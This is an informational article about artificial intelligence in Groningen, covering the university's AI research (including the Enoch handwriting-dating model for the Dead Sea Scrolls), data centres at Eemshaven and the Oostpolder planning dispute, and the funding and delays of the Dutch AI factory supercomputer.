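# AI in Groningen: university research, data centres, the Dutch AI factory and a student safety group

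## Groningen and the AI research at its university

Groningen is a city of nearly 250,000 people in the north of the Netherlands and the capital of Groningen province, which has about 600,000 inhabitants. The University of Groningen teaches and researches artificial intelligence (AI), and students run a group that discusses its risks. Technology companies run large data centres on the province's coast at Eemshaven, and a publicly funded AI supercomputer in Groningen should be fully running in early 2028.

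For decades the rest of the country knew the province mainly for its gas. In 1959 drillers near the village of Slochteren struck one of the largest gas fields in the world. Extraction lowered the pressure in the sandstone, so the rock compacted and old faults slipped, causing earthquakes. The strongest, of magnitude 3.6, hit Huizinge in 2012. The state ended regular production in October 2023 and closed the field by law in 2024. The state's recovery programme, Nij Begun ("new beginning"), compensates Groningen and northern Drenthe for the damage and includes an economic agenda of about €100 million a year for thirty years.

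Municipalities draw up local land-use plans, which must follow rules set by the Provincial Council, the province's elected assembly. The Provincial Executive, which runs the province day to day, grants many of the permits that data centres need. The national government pays for Nij Begun and can restrict where the largest data centres can be built.

### How the university organises AI

When Lambert Schomaker came to Groningen in 2001 as professor of AI, the subject belonged to the faculty of psychology, education and sociology. He recalled in the Bernoulli Institute's *In the Spotlight* (2024) that the situation there was "not ideal, to put it mildly". In early 2007 the rector and the dean of science invited him to the stone-laying of a new science building, the Bernoulliborg. About a year later his institute moved into it and changed faculties. He said people then began to take AI more seriously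 as a discipline. However, the architects had designed the rooms as offices, and the newcomers wanted robot labs. In his farewell lecture, *Phase transitions* (2024), Schomaker called the change of faculty "quite a complicated thing".

In 2018 the university merged Schomaker's old institute, ALICE (Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Engineering), with its institute for mathematics and computer science to form the Bernoulli Institute for Mathematics, Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence. According to the University of Groningen's *Research Evaluation Bernoulli Institute* (2022), it was still the only institute in the country to combine the three fields when outside reviewers visited in October 2022. It then had 66 full, associate and assistant professors. In a staff overview of August 2026, the Bernoulli Institute (2026) lists 27 researchers in the AI department, in four groups: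 ten in Cognitive Modelling, eight in Machine Learning, six in Multi-Agent Systems and three in Human-Centered Robotics.

The largest AI group studies people by building cognitive models, which are theories of how someone does a task, written as computer programs. Each program predicts, for instance, how long a person will take over each step or where they will make mistakes, and the researchers compare these predictions with the behaviour and brain activity of volunteers. Many of the models use ACT-R, a general framework for simulating human thought. According to the University of Groningen, the group has its own laboratories for eye-tracking and for EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity, and works closely with the psychologist John Anderson at Carnegie Mellon University. Its research topics include multitasking while driving and the formal debates of Tibetan monks.

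The teaching still reflects these origins. In the first year of the bachelor's degree, 15 of the 60 credits go to cognitive psychology, neuroscience and linguistics, according to the curriculum in the University of Groningen's *Artificial Intelligence*, and courses on the philosophy and ethics of AI follow in the second year. Graduates can go on to a master's in AI, which has 165 students, 59 of them in their first year, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the national study-choice site Studiekeuze123. Students rated the degree 3.9 out of 5 in 2026, the national average for such degrees. A smaller master's in computational cognitive science has 38 students, according to Qompas, another study-choice site, and its specialisations include human-centred AI and the modelling of human language.

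Groningen's roots in cognitive science are less unusual than they look. Dutch AI degrees agreed on a common framework in 2006, and the field as a whole developed close to psychology, linguistics and philosophy. When inspectors assessed the Groningen degrees for QANU's *Kunstmatige Intelligentie* (2013), the bachelor's programme's stated distinction was that it combined artificial systems such as robots, natural systems such as people and animals, and theoretical systems such as logical models. Students might, for example, study sound-recognition algorithms using what biologists know about the ear. The inspectors thought the master's stood out because it taught both the logical and the statistical tradition of AI, while comparable Dutch degrees mostly leaned towards one of them. They rated the master's "good" and the bachelor's "satisfactory", and noticed that the students they met did not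 know their programme had a distinct profile.

The department still has both traditions, with logicians in Multi-Agent Systems and neural networks in Machine Learning. The 2022 reviewers were favourable and fairly sober about the quality of the research. A citation tool had put the institute's numbers in its six focal areas on a level with those of the ten most active institutions in the world. The committee did not want to rely on that, so it asked for key publications with an explanation of why they mattered, and concluded that the work was comparable to that of other Dutch universities. It also found the organisation "overly complicated", with fifteen groups, three departments, six research topics and three interdisciplinary themes, and asked for a master plan. Teaching loads in AI and computer science were high, and the institute was still turning offices into laboratories fourteen years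 after Schomaker first ran into the problem.

### Dating the Dead Sea Scrolls from handwriting

The department's best-known recent result comes from research on old handwriting, which Schomaker pursued for most of his career. His first attempt, in the 1980s, used manually written rules for the shapes of letters. He told his farewell audience that it "utterly failed", because every new writer did something the rules did not cover. He turned to methods that find patterns in the data, and from 2009 he built Monk, a search engine for handwritten archives that keeps learning as volunteers label images of words. By his count, it gathered more than 1.1 million labels.

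The Dead Sea Scrolls are the remains of roughly a thousand Jewish manuscripts from caves near the Dead Sea, written over some three centuries around the start of the common era. Almost none bears a date, so palaeographers, who specialise in old scripts, have ordered them by the development of their letters, placing manuscripts with later-looking letter forms later. The order may well be right, but converting it into years requires reference points with known dates, and there are hardly any for much of the period.

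Popović, Dhali and colleagues (2025) set out to supply them in *Dating ancient manuscripts using radiocarbon and AI-based writing style analysis*. Mladen Popović is a Groningen specialist in the scrolls; Maruf Dhali and Schomaker contributed the machine learning. The team began with radiocarbon dating. A living animal takes in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, and after its death the amount falls at a known rate, so the carbon-14 left in a sliver of parchment shows roughly when the animal died. Chemists were involved because scholars in the 1950s had brushed castor oil on some fragments to make the ink legible, and modern oil makes an old sample look too young. The team used twenty-four of the dated samples to train a program they named Enoch.

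Enoch works on two kinds of measurement, both taken from images of the writing. Angular features record the directions in which the edges of the ink run and how sharply they turn, which captures slant and curvature. Allographic features record the shapes of the letters, that is, which variants of a form a scribe used and how often. Together they turn a manuscript into a long list of numbers, x₁ to xₙ. The program then estimates the date as a weighted sum:

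date ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The difficulty is in choosing the weights. With many features and only 24 manuscripts, countless sets of weights would reproduce the known dates perfectly and fail on the next manuscript. Ridge regression deals with this by charging a price for large weights. It looks for the weights that minimise

Σ (radiocarbon date − predicted date)² + k Σ w²

where the first sum runs over the manuscripts and the second over the weights. A large k keeps the weights small and the predictions cautious. In the Bayesian version that the team used, the penalty amounts to a prior assumption that weights lie near zero, the data determine how strong it should be, and each prediction comes with a measure of its own uncertainty. By current standards it is a very modest piece of machine learning, and with so few examples that is probably the right choice. A deep network would have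 memorised them.

To test the method, the researchers repeatedly left one manuscript out, trained on the others and predicted the missing date, as they had in their preprint, Popović, Dhali and colleagues (2024). Popović and colleagues report that the predictions missed the radiocarbon dates by 27.9 to 30.7 years on average. As a rough comparison, if the true dates were spread evenly across three centuries, always guessing the middle would give an average error of 75 years, so Enoch does clearly better. But radiocarbon dating gives a range of years for the death of an animal, not the date when the text was written, so the predictions could be further from the true date of writing.

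The team then ran Enoch on 135 undated scrolls, and palaeographers judged 79% of the results, about 107, to be realistic. It is hard to know how much this figure shows about Enoch's accuracy. The experts saw each prediction before judging it, and it is easier to find a date acceptable than to arrive at it independently. They also judged by the tradition that the study sets out to correct, since both the radiocarbon ranges and Enoch's estimates are often older than the accepted dates. A rejected prediction might therefore be Enoch's mistake or the palaeographers'. Radiocarbon dating more of the scrolls for which Enoch has already made a prediction would be a better test than another round of expert opinion.

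*Unlocking the timecode of the Dead Sea Scrolls*, the University of Groningen's announcement, dates 4Q114, a copy of part of the Book of Daniel, to the second century BCE and 4Q109, a copy of Ecclesiastes, to the third. Scholars believe the two books' anonymous authors were at work in those periods, so the copies would be almost as old as the texts. The date of 4Q114 comes directly from radiocarbon dating, and only the date of 4Q109 relies on Enoch's analysis of the handwriting.

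Brent Nongbri, a historian outside the team who writes on the dating of ancient manuscripts, welcomed the paper on his blog as "an important new study" (Nongbri, 2025, *New Radiocarbon Analysis of the Dead Sea Scrolls*). The new radiocarbon measurements alone would justify that description, because they are useful even without the program and anyone can train a different model on them.

### The work closest to AI safety

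Individual researchers work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want, but none of the four AI groups has it as its main subject. Yftah Ziser works on aligning large language models with human values, Qing Li works on making such models interpretable, and Jilles Dibangoye, who chairs the Machine Learning group, lists alignment among his interests. In the computer science department, Fatih Turkmen's team studies attacks that extract private training data from a model. Groningen has a longer tradition of studying how agents reason about one another and how they justify their conclusions.

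Rineke Verbrugge, who chairs the Multi-Agent Systems group, studies theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others. An agent without theory of mind predicts an opponent from past behaviour alone. A first-order agent models the opponent's goals, and a second-order agent also models what the opponent believes about the agent's own goals. The Bernoulli Institute lists detecting deception among the applications, since a deceiver has to model what the victim believes. Each further order takes more computation. In 2022, Harmen de Weerd, Verbrugge and Bart Verheij examined when this is worthwhile, using simulated negotiations in Colored Trails, a game in which players trade coloured chips to cross a board. Theory of mind helped the agents little in a predictable environment. When more features of the game changed from round to round, agents that used theory of mind scored higher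 than agents that relied on experience. These were small artificial agents, and the result can't be extended to language models without further work.

Verheij's own field is argumentation and law. A court decision needs reasons that the other party can challenge, but a neural network trained on past cases supplies only the decision. In 2021, Verheij, Cor Steging and Silja Renooij proposed a way to check whether a network has at least learned the right grounds. They generated artificial cases from known legal rules, trained networks on them, and then tested each condition of the rule separately with cases made for the purpose. A network can do well on ordinary test cases and still have missed a condition if the cases in which that condition decides the outcome are rare. The special cases revealed such gaps, and training data made to fit them could repair the network's reasoning. The method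 requires someone to know the rule beforehand, and in much of real life, and a good deal of real law, nobody can write the rule down completely.

Both lines of work fit into Hybrid Intelligence, a ten-year national research programme on systems that work with people and complement them. The programme is led from the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and funded by the Dutch Research Council's Gravitation scheme for large consortia. Hybrid intelligence is also a specialisation in Groningen's bachelor's and master's degrees in AI.

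Matias Valdenegro Toro takes a statistical approach to trust. He wants neural networks to estimate how uncertain their predictions are, so that a doctor, for example, can tell which ones to ignore. He works with the university hospital on models for radiotherapy and kidney function. He writes in the staff overview that current machine learning models cannot answer "I don't know". That is too strong for language models, which do decline questions, though unreliably.

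Researchers usually separate uncertainty caused by noise in the data, which extra training cannot remove, from uncertainty caused by gaps in what the model has learned, which more examples would reduce. If a medical scan is blurred, for example, a better scan is needed, whereas an unfamiliar disease calls for more training data. In 2022, Valdenegro Toro and Daniel Saromo Mori tested how well several methods keep the two kinds apart. They found that the estimates influenced each other, contrary to the theory, and that the estimate of noise became unreliable on inputs unlike the training data. Ensembles, which train several networks separately and use the spread between their answers to estimate the second kind of uncertainty, did best overall. They also multiply the computation needed for training, which is a serious drawback for large models.

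The university's neuromorphic computing centre, CogniGron, is less related to these questions. The Bernoulli Institute and the Zernike Institute for Advanced Materials founded it in February 2018, according to its first annual report (CogniGron, 2020). It aims to develop computers from materials and components that imitate the brain's synapses, partly to use much less energy.

### The Jantina Tammes School

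The university also has an AI school outside its faculties, the Jantina Tammes School of Digital Society, Technology and AI. It is named after a plant geneticist who became Groningen's first female professor in 1919. The director of the Bernoulli Institute helped set up the school, and Ming Cao, a professor of networks and robotics, became the school's director in 2022. It is one of four such schools at the university; the others deal with sustainable development, energy and climate, and public health, according to the Jantina Tammes School's *Community*.

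The school, whose motto is "digital prosperity for all", has themes, each with a coordinator whose task is to bring together researchers from different faculties and connect them with outside organisations. The word "school" is misleading, because the degrees in AI belong to the Faculty of Science and Engineering. The school's partners include the province and municipality of Groningen, the university hospital, the applied research organisation TNO, the government agencies for student finance and vehicle registration, and the computer maker Dell.

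One of the Jantina Tammes School's themes is data autonomy, roughly the control that people and organisations keep over their own data. After the first year, the school invited staff, students and policy makers to help decide how the theme should continue. The invitation, *Data Autonomy Community Update Event*, announced a Data Autonomy Index and a yearbook with the university's press.

The school's work is sometimes hard to separate from that of the faculties, since the same people work in both. Malvina Nissim, professor of computational linguistics and society, sits on the school's advisory board and coordinates the university's Humane AI Group RUG, which works on the ethics of language technology and on making it available to everyone. Enoch, the negotiating agents and the work on uncertainty came from researchers in the faculties.

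## Data centres at Eemshaven and in the rest of the province: growth and dispute

Most of the province's computing power is at Eemshaven, a seaport in the municipality of Het Hogeland. The large data centres there run search, storage and other online services as well as AI, and the published capacity figures do not separate AI from the rest.

### Why the data centres came

In a 2021 letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, the economics ministry wrote that such companies want a reliable grid that can take a large new customer, access to the internet cables that link Europe to the rest of the world, a stable government and a mild climate. The Netherlands does well on all of these. The cabinet preferred to have the largest data centres at the edges of the country, where electricity is plentiful and land less scarce, and named Eemshaven as an example.

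Eemshaven has large power stations, and data cables come ashore there, along with power cables from Norway, Denmark and an offshore wind farm. The port opened in 1973 for heavy industry, most of which never came, so it had spare land. For cooling, Google invested in 2021 in a treatment plant that supplies industrial water to companies in the port, according to the Dutch IT news site Computable.

The region also wanted the jobs that data centres could bring. *Onderbouwing gebiedsontwikkeling Oostpolder vanuit marktperspectief*, a background document for the port's expansion, lists data storage as one possible source of new jobs as gas extraction and older industries decline. The national government was already less keen, and its foreign investment agency stopped recruiting data centres in early 2020. The agency now refers interested companies to the regions.

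### Google, QTS and newcomers

Google announced its Eemshaven data centre in 2014 and opened it in 2016. Computable reported in 2022 that Google could build on about 30 hectares there. By then Google had also bought land in Winschoten, in the east of the province, and was buying 20 hectares from the municipality of Groningen at Westpoort, an industrial estate west of Hoogkerk. Buildings may cover at most eight of those 20 hectares, and Google called the site a small satellite of its other locations. Carine Bloemhoff, the alderman responsible, wanted to keep new data centres out as far as possible, but allowed this one because the municipality had made agreements with Google in 2021.

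Google made its final decision on Westpoort in 2024, shortly after construction started in Winschoten. Computable reported that Google is investing €600 million in Westpoort and expects the site to create 125 direct jobs. Google's total investment in the Netherlands is more than €3.8 billion, according to the same report.

Google is spending €600 million of its own money, or €4.8 million for each of the 125 jobs. That looks like very little employment for the money, but the job count leaves out the builders, and the electricians, guards and other contractors who work at a data centre without being on its payroll. Much of the €600 million will also never reach Groningen, because a large part of any data centre's budget goes on servers and other equipment made elsewhere. Jobs per hectare are probably a better measure for a province that is short of grid capacity and arguing about farmland.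 Westpoort will have about six for each hectare that Google bought.

QTS, an American company that rents out data-centre space, took over an existing site at Eemshaven in 2019 and has expanded it since. In June 2026 the province allowed Green Box Computing to construct a building called DC7 at Oostpolder 4, the address of an existing data-hosting site, according to Provincie Groningen's *Definitief besluit omgevingsvergunning reguliere procedure Oostpolder 4 te Eemshaven* (2026). The permit is unrelated to the planned industrial estate of the same name.

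The newest proposal is explicitly for AI. The company Oronhalo wants to install a powerful computer system, LX1, in De Halm, a former strawboard factory in Hoogkerk. The building had been a candidate for the public AI supercomputer, which is going to an existing data centre on the Zernike Campus instead. Oronhalo is continuing its permit application to the province, according to OOG Groningen's *Ontwikkelaar blijft AI-computercentrum nastreven in De Halm in Hoogkerk* (2026).

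### Capacity is not consumption

In the third quarter of 2026, Het Hogeland had 405 megawatts (MW) of IT capacity, more than any other Dutch municipality, according to Stratix's *Niet Amsterdam, maar Het Hogeland heeft de grootste datacentercapaciteit* (2026). Het Hogeland overtook Haarlemmermeer, the municipality around Schiphol airport, in September, when QTS added 45 MW at Eemshaven. Haarlemmermeer has 382 MW, and Amsterdam ranks fourth. Companies are building two more data centres at Eemshaven and have applied for permits for another three. The municipality of Groningen has only 13.5 MW, though Google's Westpoort site will add to that.

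The consultancy Stratix sells this kind of analysis to provinces and municipalities, and has advised SURF, the computing cooperative of Dutch universities, on the public AI factory. It therefore gains when governments worry about data centres, but has no obvious reason to overstate or understate the numbers.

IT capacity is the greatest electrical load that a data centre can supply and cool for its servers. If all the servers in Het Hogeland ran at that load all year, they would use

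405 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 3.5 terawatt-hours (TWh),

or nearly 3% of the 121.3 TWh that the whole country used in 2025. In practice they use less, because operators keep reserves and fill new halls gradually. Stratix's figures give an idea of the difference. Het Hogeland and Haarlemmermeer together would use 6.9 TWh at full load, but the four leading municipalities combined used only about 5.2 TWh in 2025, cooling included. Some of the capacity is newer than that, but the 45 MW from QTS accounts for only 0.4 TWh.

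Grid operators also work with two other quantities. Connection capacity is the most that the physical connection can carry. Contracted capacity is the most that the customer may draw under its contract, and is often lower. For example, a data centre could have a connection of 100 MW, a contract for 80 MW and an average load of 50 MW. The contract matters most to other customers nearby, because the grid operator has to keep those 80 MW available. Once all the capacity that the cables and substations have at busy times is under contract, new customers go on a waiting list, even if the grid has room for most of the day. This is called grid congestion, and it can occur even in a region that produces more than enough electricity.

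### The national restriction

In early 2022, after a dispute over a data centre that Meta planned in Zeewolde, the planning minister Hugo de Jonge took a preparatory decision to stop new hyperscale data centres, which are very large and usually serve one technology company. The permanent rule followed on 20 December 2023. It instructs municipalities to keep such data centres out of their local plans, according to the province of Flevoland.

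The rule applies only to data centres that are both larger than 10 hectares and have a connection capacity of 70 MW or more, Minister Mona Keijzer told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The 10 hectares refer to built floor area, not plot size, according to a written government answer to the Tweede Kamer. Only parts of Het Hogeland and of Hollands Kroon, in North Holland, are exempt.

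Google can therefore build a hyperscale data centre at Eemshaven but not in Winschoten or the city of Groningen. The planned layout for Westpoort has at most eight hectares of buildings, which is under the size limit, so the ban would not apply however much electricity the site used. During the debate with Keijzer, a member of parliament compared a similar case elsewhere to tax avoidance, permitted by the letter of the law but against its spirit. Keijzer answered that the application was older than the rules. She added that, given grid congestion, it was reasonable to ask whether smaller data centres belong everywhere. Exempting smaller sites regardless of their electricity use is a weakness in the rule, and it is growing because AI servers need far more power per square metre than ordinary ones.

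### The Oostpolder decision

Hollands Kroon wanted no very large data centres beyond those already planned, which made Het Hogeland the most likely place for the next one. It would have to be built in the Oostpolder, about 600 hectares of farmland beside the port that the province is turning into an industrial estate with 400 hectares for companies. In July 2022, Mirjam Wulfse of the Provincial Executive was open to one or at most two very large data centres there, among three to five large companies, according to Omroep Het Hogeland's *Gedeputeerde ziet mogelijkheden voor mega-data center in Eemshaven* (2022). None had applied yet.

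After the 2023 provincial elections, the farmers' party BBB, Labour (PvdA), the Christian party ChristenUnie and the regional party Groninger Belang formed a new coalition. In their agreement, they said they saw no room for data centres "in an open landscape". On 8 November 2023 the Provincial Council went further and passed a motion to exclude data centres from the Oostpolder. A month later the executive published a draft plan that still allowed hyperscale data centres under conditions. Provincie Groningen's *Gebiedsontwikkeling Oostpolder* (2023) explained that the executive first wanted to consult Het Hogeland, its partner in the project.

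At the end of May 2024 the executive announced that it would keep this possibility, for data centres of up to 50 hectares according to Computable. The council demanded an explanation a week later. In the minutes, Provinciale Staten van Groningen's *Vergadering van 5 juni 2024* (2024), Schmaal, the responsible member of the executive, insisted that he did not want data centres either. His argument was legal, and went as follows:

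1. To turn farmland into an industrial estate, the province has to show that companies need the space.
2. In 2021 the council had named a small number of promising sectors as evidence, including data centres, and the environmental studies of 2022 built on that list.
3. If the province removed data centres now, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, might find the remaining evidence too thin and annul the whole plan. The state's own lawyers considered this risk large.
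4. The plan should therefore ban data centres but let the executive grant an exception. The executive could refuse every application by pointing to the council's motion.

By law the council has no say in such an exception. Schmaal promised to consult it anyway and to accept a refusal.

GroenLinks (the Greens) and ChristenUnie replied that they had raised data centres at every earlier stage, that the executive had each time referred them to a later one, and that now it was suddenly too late. Schmaal conceded that there would have been no problem if the province had dropped the sector before the studies began. GroenLinks and its allies moved a motion of censure, which failed by 23 votes to 14.

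The legal argument is plausible but awkward. The planners had assumed that hyperscale data centres would take up 50 to 100 hectares, up to a quarter of the land for companies. Refusing them all would remove part of the need that justified the estate, so residents had reason to doubt either that need or the executive's intention to refuse.

The plan had a second legal weakness. Under nature law the council may adopt such a plan only if no reasonable scientific doubt remains about whether it would damage protected nature. In June 2025 the independent Commissie voor de milieueffectrapportage reviewed the plan's environmental report and concluded, in *Inpassingsplan bedrijventerrein Oostpolder* (2025), that such damage could not be ruled out. One concern was nitrogen, which harms plants adapted to poor soil. The province had argued that the extra amount was too small to have a visible effect,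 and that mowing and other management removed far more. The commission answered that nature reserves such as the Drentsche Aa already needed that management to recover from existing pollution. It also found no estimate of the greatest possible effect on water.

The council adopted the plan on 24 September 2025. According to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Groningen Approves 600-Hectare Oostpolder Industrial Park as Datacenters Remain Possible*, data centres may come only after other companies have leased 200 of the 600 hectares. ChristenUnie wanted to raise this to 350, but Pascal Roemers, by then the responsible member of the executive, rejected that as legally untenable. The Particle.news article is the only source for the 200-hectare condition, which the executive's letters to the council in November 2025 and April 2026 do not mention.

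The council also passed a motion asking for data centres that are largely in public hands, contribute to Dutch and European digital autonomy and fall entirely under European privacy and security law. Neither Google nor QTS would easily meet these conditions. In Provincie Groningen's *Afhandeling moties debat Oostpolder september 2025* (2026), the executive promised that a new assessment framework for digital projects would apply to the Oostpolder, but did not say whether the framework would include public ownership.

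In December 2025 the province and the municipality of Het Hogeland set up a company to develop the estate. The province holds 90% of the shares and the municipality 10%. The plan is under appeal at the Council of State, and the executive expects a ruling in the second quarter of 2027. Provincial elections are due in March 2027, so any application for an exception will probably go to a different executive, which Schmaal's promise does not legally bind.

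### The arguments for and against

Adrie Zwart's regional party, Partij voor het Noorden, objected in the June 2024 debate that very large data centres offer few jobs for the space and power they take. The right-wing parties PVV and Forum voor Democratie agreed. Bennema, of the liberal VVD, expected a data centre in the Oostpolder to bring 300 permanent full-time jobs, besides the construction work. On 50 hectares, that would again be six per hectare. He did not consider jobs decisive in a tight labour market, and gave more weight to the economic value a data centre adds and its appeal to other companies. The ministry had written in its letter that the extra jobs may be few nationally but can matter to a region.

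Zwart and the PVV pointed to businesses that could not get an electricity connection. The PVV's examples were a car wash in Delfzijl and a supermarket in Eelderwolde. Bennema replied that data storage uses electricity wherever it takes place. That is true of total consumption, but it does not help a shop on the same overloaded substation as a data centre. The ministry gave a better reply in its letter, citing the grid operators, that well-chosen locations for large data centres can relieve the grid. Data centres at Eemshaven can use offshore wind power close to where it lands, instead of it being sent across the country. Whether this helps local businesses depends on which cables and substations they share with the data centres.

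Google buys wind power from Eneco and Shell under a contract for 478 MW, and in 2024 it expected its Dutch sites to run on more than 90% carbon-free energy, measured hour by hour. Buying wind power addresses emissions but does not add grid capacity.

The PVV opposed a data centre but might accept one if the province had ample power, for instance from a nuclear plant. Other parties at the same meeting were trying to keep a nuclear plant out of Eemshaven. The grid operator TenneT needs part of the Oostpolder for a high-voltage station. Schmaal warned that if the court annulled the plan, the national government might take over the planning of the area to bring offshore wind power ashore.

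**Water.** Zwart feared for the region's fresh water in dry summers. Bennema pointed to the industrial water plant. Google has also promised to return 120% of the water it uses by 2030, but this is a worldwide average and doesn't guarantee anything for Groningen. Discharge may be a harder problem than supply. Shallow parts of the Wadden Sea are already close to the 25°C limit for warm discharges, and mercury and arsenic exceed their limits near the Oostpolder. The province wants to assess each company when it applies for a permit. The commission objected that assessing projects one by one has not prevented the Wadden Sea from becoming overburdened. Its criticism covered the whole estate, including hydrogen and battery factories, and it did not calculate the data centres' share.

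Nearly all the electricity that servers use ends up as heat. Bloemhoff made supplying this heat to the city's heating network a condition at Westpoort, and Google is equipping the building to do so. The network still needs enough capacity to take the heat and enough customers to use it. Eemshaven has few homes nearby, so heat is hard to reuse where power and space are most plentiful.

ChristenUnie would give up good farmland only for something of greater value, and doubted that data centres qualified. Zwart opposed putting more huge, box-like buildings in the countryside. Bennema saw this as a reason to group data centres on an industrial estate, and interpreted the coalition's phrase about the "open landscape" that way. Data centres take up a small area nationally, though that is little comfort to a village next to one. According to the ministry, they covered about 239 hectares in 2021,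 compared with some 10,000 for greenhouses. The province has bought farmland elsewhere as compensation and announced in June 2026 that it intended to exchange some of it with three parties.

Zwart asked why Groningen should use its strained grid to store data for the rest of the world. Bennema saw an advantage in storing data nearby and within Dutch borders. The ministry acknowledged that Dutch capacity was large compared with domestic demand, and cited a consultancy's finding that limiting growth would not endanger the country's digitalisation in the short term. It also expected Europe as a whole to need more capacity. The council's motion on the Oostpolder asked for public ownership because locating a data centre in the Netherlands does not by itself give the Dutch control over it.

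Residents near Eemshaven complained about the light from Google's data centre, and measurements began in August 2026, according to Drimble's *Lichtuitstoot datacenter onder de loep* (2026). The local Labour group had raised the issue of light from companies in the port a year earlier. Residents, the port authority, the municipality and the province now discuss light, noise, air quality and views in a joint consultation. The council asked the provincial executive to look into paying for independent advice for residents. The executive offered extra explanation of the procedures but declined to pay for advice or legal action.

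## The Dutch AI factory: money, machine and delays

The cabinet and the region had already promised money for a public AI supercomputer in the city when the Provincial Council asked for data centres in public hands. The computer is part of an AI factory, the European Union's name for a publicly funded AI supercomputer and a centre that helps companies, researchers and public bodies use it. The Dutch AI factory now has about €200 million, an office in a former tobacco factory and a place to put the computer, but it does not have the computer yet.

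### How a country gets one, and how users get computing time

The European Commission started the programme in early 2024. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the EU body that co-funds public supercomputers, selects the sites. A national consortium submits a plan and shows that its country will pay a share, and the EU adds its contribution if EuroHPC JU's governing board approves. In April 2025, ministers told the Tweede Kamer that seven proposals had succeeded in the first round and six in the second, and that the money might run out before the call closed at the end of the year. The Dutch consortium applied on 27 June, three days before the third deadline. In October 2025, the cabinet told the Tweede Kamer that the board had approved the bid on 9 October. By July 2026 there were 19 AI factories, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches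 AI Gigafactories call* (2026).

Users apply for computing time. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*, one call is for industry only, and another is open to universities, research institutes, public authorities and companies. There are three kinds of access. EuroHPC JU assesses Playground and Fast Lane applications as they come in, and Large Scale applications twice a month. The computing time is free, but in return users acknowledge it in their publications, contribute to events and submit a report afterwards.

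These rules cover the European part of each machine. In Groningen the consortium and its Dutch funders will decide who uses the rest. Small innovative companies, researchers and public bodies can apply for it, but the procedure did not exist yet when the economics minister answered a member of parliament's questions (Jansen and Karremans, 2025). The region made its contribution conditional on priority for regional users, who should get at least 25% of the computing power, according to Gemeente Groningen's *Ontwikkelingen AI-Faciliteit* (2025). The municipal executive wrote there that these users would have access at the lowest possible cost, so it may not be free.

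The AI factory is for the pre-commercial phase, when users develop and test a model. A company that then wants to run its model for thousands of paying customers will have to find computing power elsewhere.

### Who is in the consortium and what the money is for

The consortium has five members. The Dutch AI Factory Foundation, set up for the purpose, led the application and will manage the facility. SURF, the universities' computing cooperative, which already runs the national supercomputer Snellius, looks after the hardware and its housing. TNO contributes expertise in AI and data sharing and develops applications with companies and governments. The Dutch AI Coalition (AIC4NL) brings in its national network of companies and institutions, and Samenwerking Noord brings in its network in the north.

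The University of Groningen and its hospital, the UMCG, are not members, but both support the project. Two of the hospital's leaders, Stephanie Klein Nagelvoort-Schuit and Wiro Niessen, were among the initiators, according to ICT&health's *European funding for Dutch AI factory approved* (2025).

The cabinet gave the Tweede Kamer in December 2025 the exact contributions:

| Contributor | € million |
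|---|---|
| Ministry of Economic Affairs | 31.0 |
| Ministry of Defence | 30.0 |
| Ministry of Education, Culture and Science | 3.935 |
| Ministries of the Interior, Agriculture and Health, 2.0 each | 6.0 |
| Nij Begun, the recovery programme for the gas region | 60.0 |
| EuroHPC JU | 71.7 |
| **Total** | **202.635** |

The totals in circulation differ mostly because of rounding. Ministers usually speak of €200 million, news reports that drop the decimals from each part give €201 million, and the exact sum rounds to €203 million. In an earlier budget answer to the Tweede Kamer in 2025, the Dutch part was €127.9 million, €3 million less than in December.

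In April 2025 the municipal executive expected the EU to pay half and the state and the region to pay a quarter each. The EU and the state are instead paying about 35% each and the region almost 30%. The region's 25% of the computing power equals the share of the cost it was expected to pay, but is less than the share it is actually paying.

Karremans, the economics minister, wrote that just over €150 million would go to the supercomputer, including all its running costs, and €50 million to the expertise centre. The 72-month contract for the machine, which includes delivery, installation and maintenance, is worth an estimated €64.1 million before VAT, according to EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation and hardware and software maintenance of NLAIF Supercomputer* (2026). Subtracting the machine and the expertise centre from the total leaves about €88 million for running the computer.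 Karremans did not break this down, but housing, electricity and staff presumably take most of it.

The Dutch payments run until 2030, with the largest in 2026 (€42.1 million) and 2030 (€35.6 million). If the computer is fully running in early 2028, the payments will end less than three years later. The region's contribution is in principle a one-off. The large final Dutch payment may be intended to cover later years. If it is not, someone will have to find more money partway through the machine's useful life.

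### A later and smaller machine

Edwin Kuipers of the Dutch AI Coalition presented the plan to Groningen's municipal council on 14 May 2025. *Nederlandse AI-factory* (Kuipers, 2025) scheduled the expertise centre to start in the first quarter of 2026 and the supercomputer in the second or third quarter. By October 2025 the supercomputer was due to be fully running in 2027, according to Techzine's *The Netherlands to get AI factory thanks to €70 million from Europe*. In December the cabinet expected it to open in late 2027 or early 2028. A progress letter to the Tweede Kamer in July 2026 gave the current date of early 2028.

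The project is roughly a year behind the schedule in the University of Groningen's *AI Factory in Groningen* (2025), which said that construction would begin in 2026 and that the facility should be operational by 2027. Compared with the slide from a month earlier, in May 2025, the delay seems to be about a year and a half, but the slide only had the word "start", which might have meant the start of construction. The expertise centre has slipped less, from early to mid-2026.

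The Netherlands does not control the whole timetable, because EuroHPC JU is buying the machine, in cooperation with SURF, and will own it. EuroHPC JU opened the tender in March 2026 as a competitive dialogue, a procedure in which the buyer discusses possible solutions with shortlisted suppliers before they make final offers. The result is due in January 2027. SURF had just awarded a contract for the data centre, not the supercomputer, when some news reports in September 2026 described the supercomputer tender as finished.

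Kuipers promised more than 2,000 GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in training AI models. One existing Dutch research system has 640, of which 352 are a newer type and 288 an older one, according to slides from Nikhef, the national institute for subatomic physics. Nobody has published a definitive specification. Frederik Jansen, a member of parliament for Forum voor Democratie, asked whether the Czech machine Karolina, with about 1,600 ordinary processors and 500 GPUs, was the model for Groningen. Karremans answered that the numbers depended on the tender, but the Dutch machine would have more GPUs than ordinary processors.

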